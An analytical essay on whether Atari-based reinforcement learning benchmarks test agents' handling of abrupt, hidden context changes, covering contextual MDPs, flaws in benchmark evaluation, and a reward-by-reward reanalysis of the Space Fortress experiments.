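# Do reinforcement learning benchmarks such as the Arcade Learning Environment miss abrupt, context-dependent change?

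## What does the Arcade Learning Environment measure, and what is an abrupt, context-dependent change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Researchers usually write this arrangement as a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything that bears on what comes next. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

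G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software from 2013 that lets a program play Atari 2600 games, is one of the most used sets of tasks for comparing learning algorithms. In 2018 Agarwal, Hope and Sycara argued that these games lack abrupt changes of context that call for a different strategy. As a remedy, they proposed Space Fortress, a game in which the right way to fire changes partway through. Whether they were right depends on what an ALE score measures and what counts as such a change.

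### Atari games as a test

The ALE wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the agent typically receives the screen as an image of 210 by 160 pixels and sends back one of 18 actions, which are nine joystick positions with or without the fire button pressed. The reward is the change in the player's score since the last step. An episode starts from a reset and usually ends when the player loses the last life.

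Hardly any agent plays the game in this raw form. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) describes the processing between the game and the agent. By default, the software repeats each chosen action for four frames and merges the last two into one image, because Atari hardware often drew an object only on every other frame. The agent's network receives a stack of the latest four merged images, which lets it detect which way things are moving. The stack spans only 16 frames, about a quarter of a second of play, so the agent loses anything earlier that left no mark on the screen unless its algorithm has a memory of its own. Castro concludes that the ALE is, strictly, a partially observed problem.

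Most agents also clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that one learning rate works across games whose points differ by orders of magnitude. With clipping, a gain of 1 point and a gain of 1,000 points give the agent the same reward. The reported score is the full sum of points, without clipping or discounting, so it differs from the quantity the agent is trained to maximise.

A standard training run lasts 200 million frames (50 million decisions), or about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. The shorter 100k benchmark allows 100,000 decisions (400,000 frames, just under two hours) and tests how much an algorithm can learn from little experience.

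One more piece of the protocol matters here, because a reader could mistake it for the kind of change at issue. The console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues exploited this with an algorithm they called the Brute, which remembers the best sequence of moves found so far and replays it with occasional random departures. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network method. Their remedy was "sticky actions". On every frame, with probability ς, the emulator ignores the agent's new action a and repeats the one it executed before:

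Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς; Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

With ς at the recommended 0.25, a new command takes effect a third of a frame late on average. The Brute's score in Asterix fell sharply to 308, while DQN's slipped to 3,123. Sticky actions therefore penalise memorisation, but they do not change the context. The probability of a delay is the same on every frame, and a good policy never stops being good partway through.

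Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of random play and "human" is the average score of a reference player, who Castro notes was the games tester DQN's developers employed. If random play earns 200 points and the human 1,200, an agent with 1,700 points scores 1.5. Researchers then combine the scores from all games and several training runs into one number, often the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme results cannot dominate.

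A score of this kind can easily hide a local failure. Suppose that 100 of the human's 1,200 points come from a rare phase that requires the opposite tactics. An agent that earns one and a half times the human's points everywhere else, and nothing in that phase, finishes with 1,650 points and a normalised score of 1.45, and the results table doesn't show the failure.

Researchers mostly train a separate agent on each game, and Machado and colleagues recommend measuring its average score over the last episodes of training, 100 of them in their own results. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Atari experiments evaluate a policy on exactly the environment it was trained on. So an ALE score measures how well a general learning method, starting from scratch, masters a fixed game after a fixed amount of practice.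 This is a demanding test, and DQN became famous for doing well on it, but it doesn't directly measure how an agent copes when the rules change.

Five algorithms recur in the experiments on this subject. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each reward r, it moves its estimate towards r + γ·max q̃(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and q̃ is an older copy of the same network. Rainbow is DQN with several later improvements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists prioritised replay of past experience and estimates of the whole distribution of returns among them. A2C trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come, and favours actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. PPO is an actor-critic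 method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. IMPALA is an actor-critic method in which many machines play in parallel, with a correction for the lag between the copies that play and the copy that learns.

### Contexts, and why a hidden one is a different problem

The usual formal tool for talking about changed conditions is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) defined in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. It consists of a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function that assigns to each context c its own MDP:

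M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ(y | x, a), rᶜ(x), π₀ᶜ)

All contexts share the same states and actions, but the probability pᶜ of moving from state x to state y, the reward rᶜ and the distribution π₀ᶜ of starting states can all depend on the context c. The motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device, which the site may not know. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) adds that a context need not change all of these quantities. For example, friction in a robot's joint changes the effect of an action, while moving a goal from the agent's right to its left changes only which actions are rewarded.

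If the agent receives c along with the state x, the pair (x, c) is a larger state and the problem can remain an ordinary MDP. If c is latent, the agent sees only x, and two situations that look identical can respond differently to the same action. The observations then lack the Markov property, and the problem becomes a partially observed MDP (POMDP). The best action depends on what has happened so far, because past rewards and transitions are the only evidence about c. A DQN agent that sees only the current screen stack has one estimate for each action on a given screen, and that estimate drifts towards an average over the contexts in which the screen occurred.

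A context can be hidden in practice even when the observation fully determines it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) had an agent guess the category of a pictured item of clothing until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. The picture fully determines the answer, but an agent trained on a limited set of pictures cannot be sure how to classify a new one, so for that agent the category is in effect unobserved. DQN, trained as if the task were an ordinary MDP, repeated the same wrong guess. Agents that guessed randomly after a first mistake, or worked down their list of candidates, performed the same in training but better on new pictures. A failure to adapt therefore does not by itself prove that the designers hid the context, since the agent may not have learned to recognize it from what was on the screen.

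### When the change comes

Papers often use the word "change" to mean different situations, which call for different abilities. Timing is the first source of confusion.

In the strict definition, the context cannot change during an episode. Kirk and colleagues set the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) to zero whenever c′ differs from c. The context is like a game level number that is drawn at the start and kept to the end. Hallak and colleagues kept context separate from state because of this constancy, since adding a constant to the state only produces several separate worlds with no path between them. Much recent work follows the same convention. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn a model of their environment, uses a latent context that varies physical properties such as gravity between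 episodes but not within them.

Changes within an episode need a different model, such as the hidden-mode MDP, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 1999. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes it as having a small number of modes, each a stationary MDP that needs its own policy. One mode is active at a time, and the environment jumps randomly between modes in a way the agent cannot observe. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar model with an unknown number of unobserved contexts that switch abruptly during an episode. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) similarly divides each episode into segments of irregular length, with a stable context in each. The complaint about Atari concerns this kind of change, which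 the standard contextual MDP, taken literally, leaves out.

The third possibility is that the world shifts during training, which may span many episodes. The agent's weights must then change too, and new learning may damage old learning. According to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), research on this kind of continual learning usually models the shift as a sequence of separate tasks with abrupt boundaries, though the paper itself studies gradual drift.

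Whether a change counts as a context change depends partly on how the problem is described, because one can always include a changing context in the state and treat the result as a single MDP, where a "context change" is one more transition. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes context from state by how fast each changes. A robot's joint angles are state because they change after every action, while the friction of the floor is context because it stays the same for a long time. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it gives no sharp boundary, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether a given phase of a video game is a context or just a state.

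### Whether the agent can see it

A toy game shows how visibility and timing interact. On each of ten steps, the agent chooses a number a between −1 and +1 and receives the reward c × a, where c starts as +1 or −1 with equal chance. One agent sees c. A second doesn't see c but remembers its last reward. It starts with a = +1 or −1, then repeats its action after a gain and reverses it after a loss. A third neither sees c nor remembers anything. In one version of the game, c stays the same for all ten steps, and in the other it changes sign once, without warning, at some step after the first.

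| Agent | Expected total, c constant | Expected total, c flips once |
|---|---|---|
| Sees c | 10 | 10 |
| Does not see c, remembers last reward | 9 | 7 |
| Does not see c, no memory | 0 | 0 |

The second agent scores 3 points less than the one that sees c. Its first guess earns 0 on average instead of 1, and at the flip it loses 1 instead of gaining 1. An experimenter would be wrong to blame this gap on poor learning, because the agent loses these points while finding out what the other agent can see. The third agent scores 0 in both versions, so we can't tell from a zero in the last row whether the trouble was the flip, the missing signal or the missing memory.

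*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt from their recent history with fixed weights, makes a similar distinction. It classifies settings by what changes, when it changes, and what evidence the agent gets of the change, and it treats announced reward switches and latent recurring dynamics as tests of different abilities. However, it doesn't classify settings by overlap, which determines whether an agent needs to adapt at all.

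### Whether one policy will do

In a single step of the toy game, an agent that must choose one fixed action a for both contexts earns an average reward of ½a − ½a = 0, whatever a is, because any action that helps in one context hurts by the same amount in the other. An agent that knows the context c plays a = c and earns 1.

Now suppose the reward is 1 − (a − m)², where m is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. An agent that knows m plays a = m and earns 1. An agent that doesn't know m can play 0.5 every time and earn 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. These contexts overlap almost completely, so a benchmark made of them would barely distinguish an agent that reads the context from one that ignores it.

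There is a continuous range of games between these two. If the two targets are a distance d apart, the best fixed action is their midpoint, which has a loss of d²/4. The loss is 0.01 at d = 0.2 and 1 when the targets are −1 and +1, as in the sign-flip game.

Beukman and colleagues describe the spatial version, in which the context decides which of several circular areas holds the reward. If the circles share a common region, an agent that cannot tell the contexts apart goes straight there and loses little reward. If there is no common region, the agent must visit the circles one after another, and Beukman and colleagues prove that its average performance is arbitrarily poor in some such problems.

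In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition of non-overlapping contexts. After returns are rescaled with bounds set for each environment, contexts are non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every policy that acts on the current state alone falls short of the best policy by at least ε in at least one context. Read literally, this definition includes too much. The pair 0.4 and 0.6 qualifies, with ε = 0.01 if rewards run from 0 to 1, although the difference would not matter in practice. They treat the definition as conceptual and assign labels by judging whether the control laws conflict and how well strong context-blind agents perform. In their Actuator Inversion Benchmark, a set of simulated control tasks, some contexts reverse the effect of every motor command. Overlap is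 best measured by how much reward the best context-blind policy loses, and a benchmark's designers should state any cut-off they choose.

The same quantity distinguishes a merely sudden change from one that matters. If m jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 in a single step, the reward of an agent that keeps playing 0.4 drops from 1 to 0.96. If c flips, the reward of an agent that keeps playing +1 drops from 1 to −1. Both changes are instantaneous, but only the flip immediately makes good behaviour bad. From here on, "abrupt change" means a change of that kind.

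## Do standard game benchmarks reward narrow performance gains?

The complaint that Atari lacks abrupt changes is part of a wider criticism that researchers who compete for the highest average score on a fixed set of games may get better at those games without getting better at building agents that learn. Most of the evidence for this criticism comes from Atari itself and is fairly damaging, but less of it than one might expect concerns context.

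Competition over average scores shapes what people publish. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found in *Position* that 91% of those with experiments relied on performance evaluation. The typical paper proposes an algorithm and shows that it beats older ones on benchmark problems. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) write in *Revisiting Rainbow* that, in their experience, a new method has little chance of acceptance at a major conference without results on Atari or a similar standard suite.

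Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that training on one Atari game takes about five days on a specialised graphics processor, so five runs on each of 57 games would take about 1,425 days of computing. Researchers therefore have good reason to run few repeats, test on fewer games, and copy competing methods' scores from earlier papers.

### Tuning and averaging

Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a designer fixes before training starts. The ALE's creators chose theirs on five games and then tested on the others. Machado and colleagues recommended keeping this split, because a method can overfit a suite of only 60 games, but they found that researchers often ignored it and sometimes tuned separately for each game. Castro reports that by 2025, papers commonly presented results on the same set of games they used for tuning. That set is often only part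 of the suite, and which games it includes can reverse the ranking of DQN and Rainbow.

The way researchers combine scores adds a further distortion. A suite score has roughly this form:

score of algorithm i = Σⱼ qⱼ · E[g(Xᵢⱼ)]

Here Xᵢⱼ is the algorithm's raw score in game j, g rescales it, E averages over training runs, and qⱼ is that game's weight. The weights are usually equal, which lets one game dominate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two well-known algorithms reached human-normalised scores above 50 in the game James Bond. (This is not the Agarwal who proposed Space Fortress.) In a mean over 55 games, a score of 50 in one game adds 0.9, almost as much as human-level play in every game would.

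The interquartile mean removes such outliers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adopts it for that reason. But it discards the worst quarter of results along with the best. For example, an agent with normalised scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 in eight games has an interquartile mean of 1. If it improves from 0 to 0.8 in both of the games where it fails, the interquartile mean and the median both stay at 1. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a score of 1, with no credit for exceeding it. In the example, the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

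The choice of summary also changed the order of algorithms in real results, when published algorithms were compared after 200 million frames. Recent algorithms mostly had higher averages but seemed to do worse in the games where agents were still below human level, as one would expect if researchers were trying to raise the average.

A high score in one game can be misleading. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the goal.

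### Gains with another explanation

The Brute, the memorising program described earlier, is the clearest example. Bellemare and colleagues, who introduced it, reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. DQN's designers had tried to prevent memorisation by starting each game with a random number of idle moves, but Machado and colleagues point out that a Brute-like method still does well under that rule, because the game is just as predictable after the idle moves end. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the episode, which is why they exposed the Brute's reliance on memorisation. Other work has adopted them, including *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), which uses sticky actions in all its experiments.

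A dispute over the 100k benchmark concerned tuning. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. It trains a network to predict the next frames of a game, then trains a PPO agent inside the predictions. The agent makes about 100,000 decisions in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one. They reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as much real experience to match SimPLe on more than half of the 26 games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway. But they had tuned Rainbow for runs of a million decisions, ten times the length of the test.

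van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, suspected that the learned model wasn't the source of the gain. Rainbow stores its past experience and can study it repeatedly without playing any further, which gives it much of what a model would. They made Rainbow learn after every decision instead of every fourth, start learning after 1,600 decisions instead of 20,000, and look 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when estimating returns. This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions, was roughly 25% ahead by 100,000, and did better in 17 of the 26 games. It replayed 3.2 million stored transitions, against SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

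Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached a similar conclusion by counting training updates per real decision. Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four decisions. When Kielak raised that to eight updates per decision, Rainbow beat SimPLe in 13 games and lost in 13. In Freeway, a showcase game for SimPLe, this version of Rainbow scored 25, compared with 16.7 for SimPLe and 0.1 for the Rainbow in the original comparison. It trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

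The final version of the SimPLe paper accepts the tie at 13 games each, and notes that van Hasselt and colleagues had compared their results with an earlier, weaker set of SimPLe results. Castro's later summary that tuned Rainbow was "significantly stronger" therefore slightly overstates the result, though SimPLe's lead did vanish. A learned model may still be a good idea, but these scores gave no reason to prefer one.

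Something similar happened with DQN's optimiser, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the network's weights. The original DQN used RMSProp, and many of its successors switched to Adam while also introducing the idea they were named after. To separate the effects of these two changes, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded everything that DQN agents experienced during 200 million frames in each of 60 games. They then trained new agents on the recordings alone. A score of 100% equals that of the fully trained original DQN.

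| Agent trained on the recordings | Median score | Games (of 60) in which it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with RMSProp | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of returns | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, their own method | 123.8% | 49 |

Changing the optimiser closed about four fifths of the performance gap between DQN and QR-DQN. The comparison is clean because every agent learned from the same recordings, but it concerns agents that learn without playing.

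Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that the performance of DQN with Adam overlaps heavily with that of C51, which researchers had considered substantially better than DQN. Obando-Ceron and Castro also found a large improvement across 60 games, but their headline comparison changed both the optimiser and the loss function, so it is uncertain how much the loss function contributed. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) found no benefit from using their loss function in Rainbow, but a considerable one from quadrupling the learning rate.

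Luck also affects scores. Two training runs of the same algorithm can end far apart, and most papers on the 100k benchmark reported only three or five runs. To see what a typical paper might have reported, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games and drew small samples from the results. For one algorithm, SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, over a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs. The team also found that CURL had appeared to beat the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues because its scores were reported in a more generous way. When both were reported the same way, Rainbow scored higher.

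### Where Atari scores stand

Human-normalised scores have no upper limit, so "saturated" means that further gains have become hard to find. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score in all 57 games of the usual set. Superhuman performance took a little longer on the 100k benchmark. In Kielak's table from 2020, the retuned Rainbow beat the human reference in one of the 26 games and SimPLe in three, but Castro notes that an agent had reached superhuman performance on the same budget by 2023. In 2025 Castro described a general sense that the ALE was saturated and uninteresting, which gave researchers an incentive to move to suites where improvement is easier to show.

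The description "narrow gains" fits the average across games better than it fits every individual game. As leading algorithms' scores get closer, the differences between them approach the size of the variation between runs of the same algorithm, so it takes more computing to detect a smaller improvement.

### Understanding instead of scores

Castro argues that researchers should stop treating higher scores as the goal. Few people need a superhuman Atari player. Researchers hoped the techniques would transfer to practical problems, but most successful applications so far have needed a team of specialists. Castro blames this partly on research that reports an agent's success without explaining it, and partly on imprecise descriptions of the game setup. For example, some widely used software libraries end a training episode when the player loses one life, while others wait until the game is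 over. This setting alone can change results considerably, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret the scores. Castro wants researchers to state such choices, test hypotheses, and report results game by game.

Jordan and colleagues reach a similar position by considering how much computing sound statistics require. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic problems, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and problem, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated experiments of ordinary size and checked how often the reported 95% confidence intervals were wrong. They concluded that intervals are untrustworthy below about 100 runs per algorithm and problem, while highly cited papers commonly use 1, 3 or 5. Even at 100 runs, with all problems weighted equally, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Doing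 100 runs would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing than researchers now use.

They add that even a perfect benchmark shows only that an algorithm did well. They want researchers to also run controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. About 35% of the papers in their survey already included such experiments.

The figure of 100 runs probably shouldn't be applied to Atari unchanged, because the number needed depends on how close the algorithms are in performance, and Jordan and colleagues found that testing on more problems reduces the uncertainty. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues are more hopeful because they obtained good interval estimates from as few as ten runs per game by pooling runs across the 26 games of the 100k benchmark. Nobody defends using only three runs, but there is disagreement over whether benchmarking is beyond repair or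 merely done carelessly, and that depends on how many runs researchers can afford.

Episodes like SimPLe's show that chasing scores can mislead people, but they aren't evidence that research aimed at understanding transfers any better. To support that claim, Castro's case would need a comparison of the two kinds of research on new problems.

### What a shared suite is good for

The same episodes can also count in the benchmark's favour. Van Hasselt and colleagues could test SimPLe's claim within months because the 26 games, the budget and the reference scores were already shared. Without a shared suite, the mistaken explanation might have lasted much longer. Despite the criticism, Castro argues for keeping the ALE because reviewers know its quirks and because professional designers made its games to entertain people, so no researcher could shape them to suit a favoured method.

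There is also some evidence that gains on Atari carry over, at least to other fixed tasks. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, was originally tested on the ALE. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the experiment on four small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on five miniature versions of Atari games. Rainbow again performed best overall, but the benefits of its individual parts were less consistent. Estimating the whole distribution of returns, which had helped on the ALE, sometimes made DQN worse when added by itself.

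### Measuring badly and not measuring

A suite's score is a weighted sum of results on its games, and it can go wrong in two ways. Researchers can estimate the results poorly, with too few runs or a badly tuned competing algorithm, or weight them so that one game dominates the total. More runs, equal effort on tuning and separate games for testing would fix most of this. The suite can also lack any game that tests a particular ability, in which case the score will not reflect that ability however carefully researchers measure and weight the other games.

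Agarwal, Hope and Sycara argue that Atari doesn't test how agents handle abrupt change. The problems with SimPLe, optimisers and small samples don't support this claim, since even a perfectly reliable ranking of Atari agents could leave out that ability. Likewise, a suite full of context changes would produce unreliable rankings if its users ran three seeds and neglected the baselines. A rare change inside an ordinary game is an intermediate case, because it affects the score, but so little that an agent that fails to handle it loses almost no points.

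The Brute is the only case here that gives the complaint some support, though as a method and not as evidence. An agent can score well on Atari games without responding to what is on the screen. Machado and colleagues recount that Bellemare's group and another group showed this in 2015 with agents that replayed a memorised sequence of moves and matched the best scores of the time. The same check works for context, with a context-blind agent in the Brute's place. If it scores as well as an agent that can tell the contexts apart, given equal tuning and enough runs, the suite does not measure that ability, however many changes its games seem to contain.

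## What did the Space Fortress experiments find, and do they show that agents cannot read context?

In *Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2018), Agarwal, Hope and Sycara wrote that benchmarks like the ALE "conspicuously miss" two features of real-world problems: abrupt, context-dependent shifts in strategy and sensitivity to time. They conceded that Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest need a little of both, but thought these were minor parts of the games that researchers can't vary. In *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, from May of that year, they had written only that the best strategy in Atari games "does not usually have to change abruptly". They also reported that an intensive search had found no prior work on learning abrupt context changes, although researchers had modelled such changes with the hidden-mode MDP since 1999.

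Agarwal, Hope and Sycara softened their complaint in *Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning* (January 2019), the workshop version of the September paper, where they wrote that the benchmarks "do not emphasize" the need to change strategy according to latent contexts. But they made a stronger claim about why agents fail, blaming insensitivity to context alone. In September they had also blamed sparse rewards. They kept the January wording in *Learning Context-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, a conference paper from October 2019.

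Experiments on Space Fortress can't show what Atari games contain. They can show whether a context change defeats good algorithms, and why.

### How the game works

Psychologists built Space Fortress in the 1980s to study how people learn complex skills. The player flies a ship around a frictionless arena and fires missiles at a fortress in the centre, which turns to follow the ship and fires shells back. A collision with a wall or a shell destroys the ship, and a new one appears at a random position. The game always lasts three minutes, and the aim is to destroy the fortress as many times as possible.

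Destroying the fortress requires two opposite ways of firing. The fortress has a vulnerability count v, which starts at 0 and appears on the screen as a bar.

1. While v is below 10, each hit adds 1, provided that more than 250 milliseconds separate the shots. Faster fire sets v back to 0.
2. When v reaches 10, slow hits have no further effect. Two shots less than 250 milliseconds apart destroy the fortress.
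3. A new fortress then appears with v at 0, and slow fire is right again.

This is an abrupt change within an episode, because slow fire is the only thing that works until a single hit makes it a waste of missiles. A player has to fire slowly to build up v and then fast to destroy the fortress.

But a player could destroy one fortress after another without watching the bar by repeating a fixed rhythm of ten slow shots and a quick pair for three minutes, as long as the shots landed. The rhythm would still work after one miss, because the first shot of the pair also follows a slow gap and can supply the missing hit. In May, Agarwal and colleagues described the game's transitions as completely deterministic, the property that the Brute exploited in Atari. They didn't test a player that follows a rhythm blindly, so we don't know how much of the game such a player could master.

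### What the agents scored

The experiments used two versions of the game. In Youturn, the player has to steer the ship. In Autoturn, the ship always points at the fortress, so the only actions are fire, thrust and do nothing.

The agents received the screen as an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image, together with the three previous images, and chose an action 30 times a second. Agarwal and colleagues trained A2C, PPO and Rainbow for 45 million steps, or about 8,300 games. They used two kinds of network for A2C and PPO, one with a recurrent layer that can carry information from step to step and one with no memory beyond the four images.

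The human scores came from a study of skill acquisition in which 117 people (102 according to a table caption) played 20 games each, with 52 people on Autoturn and 65 on Youturn. The experimenters told every player the rules beforehand, including the change in firing rate at v = 10. The agents had to discover this themselves, but they had over 400 times as much practice.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the agents with three reward schemes. The default scheme rescales the game's own points, which are +100 for destroying a fortress, −100 for losing a ship and −2 for each missile. The dense scheme adds a reward for every hit. The third scheme, called "eased" in the table, rewards increases in v instead of hits and adds a bonus for destroying the fortress. They describe this scheme as making context identification easier.

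| Event | Default | Dense | Eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the fortress | +1 | +1 | +1, plus a bonus of 2 |
| Losing the ship | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Firing a missile | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Slow hit while v is below 10 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Slow hit when v is 10 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Resetting v by firing too fast | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The researchers reported results in the game's own points, whichever rewards they used in training. The next table gives the average score per game, with the average number of fortresses destroyed in brackets.

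| Player | Training reward | Autoturn | Youturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, all 20 games | – | 1,810 (28.2) | −169 (11.4) |
| Humans, last 5 games | – | 1,989 (30.3) | 216 (14.4) |
| A2C | Default | −2,685 (0) | −5,859 (0) |
| PPO | Default | −2,502 (0) | −5,269 (0) |
| Rainbow | Default | −8,327 (0) | −9,378 (0) |
| A2C | Dense | −4,116 (0) | −4,781 (1.3) |
| PPO | Dense | −1,294 (1) | −1,435 (0.94) |
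| Rainbow | Dense | −6,161 (0) | −4,894 (0) |
| A2C, with memory | Eased | −1,641 (3) | −2,444 (11) |
| PPO, no memory | Eased | 2,337 (41) | 2,235 (40) |
| PPO, with memory | Eased | 2,510 (43) | 2,356 (41) |
| Rainbow | Eased | −2,973 (1.2) | −4,112 (0) |

No agent destroyed a fortress under the default rewards, and hardly any did under the dense ones. With eased rewards, PPO beat the human average by a wide margin in both versions, though its best Autoturn score of 2,870 was below the best human score of 3,000. In Youturn, A2C destroyed about as many fortresses as the average person, so it was switching its rate of fire fairly often, but it lost so many points on ships and missiles that its score was very low.

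Agarwal and colleagues reasoned that the dense scheme had dealt with sparse rewards, so something else must explain the remaining failure. PPO succeeded under the eased scheme, which made the switching points obvious, so they concluded that insensitivity to context was the main cause. But the eased scheme also changed how much an agent gained by responding to the context.

### Under the dense rewards, ignoring the switch cost little

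We can estimate what different ways of playing would have earned. Suppose the ship is never lost, every missile hits without delay, and a slow shot comes every 8 steps (267 milliseconds, the shortest wait over 250). Suppose also that each fortress takes twelve shots: ten to build v, another after a slow gap, and a last one four steps later. One fortress then takes 11 × 8 + 4 = 92 steps, or about three seconds, so a game of 5,400 steps has room for 58.

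| Way of playing, per game | Default | Dense | Eased | Game points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires slowly throughout | −34 | 641 | −24 | −1,350 |
| Switches correctly | 23 | 727 | 727 | about 4,400 |

Under the dense scheme, an agent that fires slowly for the whole game takes 675 shots and earns 0.95 from each, for a total of 641. Perfect play earns 727, so this agent gets 88% of the best possible training reward while ignoring the context and never destroying a fortress. Under the eased scheme, the same behaviour earns ten points for the first ten hits and then loses 0.05 with every further missile, so it scores lower than an agent that does nothing.

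The exact figures depend on the assumptions. For example, if the eased scheme also deducts a point when v falls to 0 after the fortress is gone, correct play earns about 669 instead of 727, but the contrast between the two schemes barely changes.

PPO's results fit this calculation surprisingly well. Constant slow fire without losing a ship would score −1,350 game points, because each of the 675 missiles loses 2 points. PPO with dense rewards scored −1,294 in Autoturn and −1,435 in Youturn, and destroyed about one fortress per game. Agarwal and colleagues saw in recordings that the agent had learned to avoid losing its ship and to fire at the fortress, but not when to switch. The dense scheme rewarded more or less this behavior, so the agent may have been doing rather well by the reward it was trained on. Its results look terrible because the researchers evaluated it with a different score,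 and hits add nothing to that score unless they lead to a destroyed fortress.

This doesn't fully explain the failure. A perfect learner would still switch to gain the last 12%, and PPO did not. But reinforcement learning agents often settle for a policy somewhat worse than the best one, even in games with no context. Before blaming the context, we would want to see the same algorithm do better on a matched game without the switch, and the researchers didn't run one. They also didn't test the two changes in the eased scheme separately in September, so we can't tell how much came from ending the reward for useless hits and how much from the bonus.

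### Under the default rewards, it was barely worth firing

The default scheme raises a different problem, which is that discounting shrinks rewards that come after v has built up. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and a step lasts only 33 milliseconds. Bringing v to 10 takes about 2.5 seconds, or 75 steps, and 0.99⁷⁵ is 0.47. So at the start of the build-up, a reward at the end counts for slightly less than half of its full value. An ALE agent makes 15 decisions a second, so with the same discount factor, a reward 2.5 seconds away would count for 69% of its full value.

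Losing half of a reward would not matter much if the agent had nothing to pay for it, but every missile costs 0.05 and most of the missiles come before the reward. With the timing assumed above, the first shot is at step 0 and the twelfth at step 84, so the discounted value of destroying one fortress is

0.99⁸⁴ − 0.05 × (0.99⁰ + 0.99⁸ + … + 0.99⁸⁰ + 0.99⁸⁴) ≈ 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03

Adding all the later fortresses brings the total to only about 0.05, the penalty for firing one missile. If the agent fires every 10 steps instead of every 8, the value of the first fortress drops to −0.02, and the agent would do better not to fire. Even if the tenth hit also counts as the first of the pair, so that eleven shots are enough instead of twelve, the value when firing every 8 steps is only 0.09. Without discounting, a fortress that takes twelve shots is worth 0.4, a clear gain.

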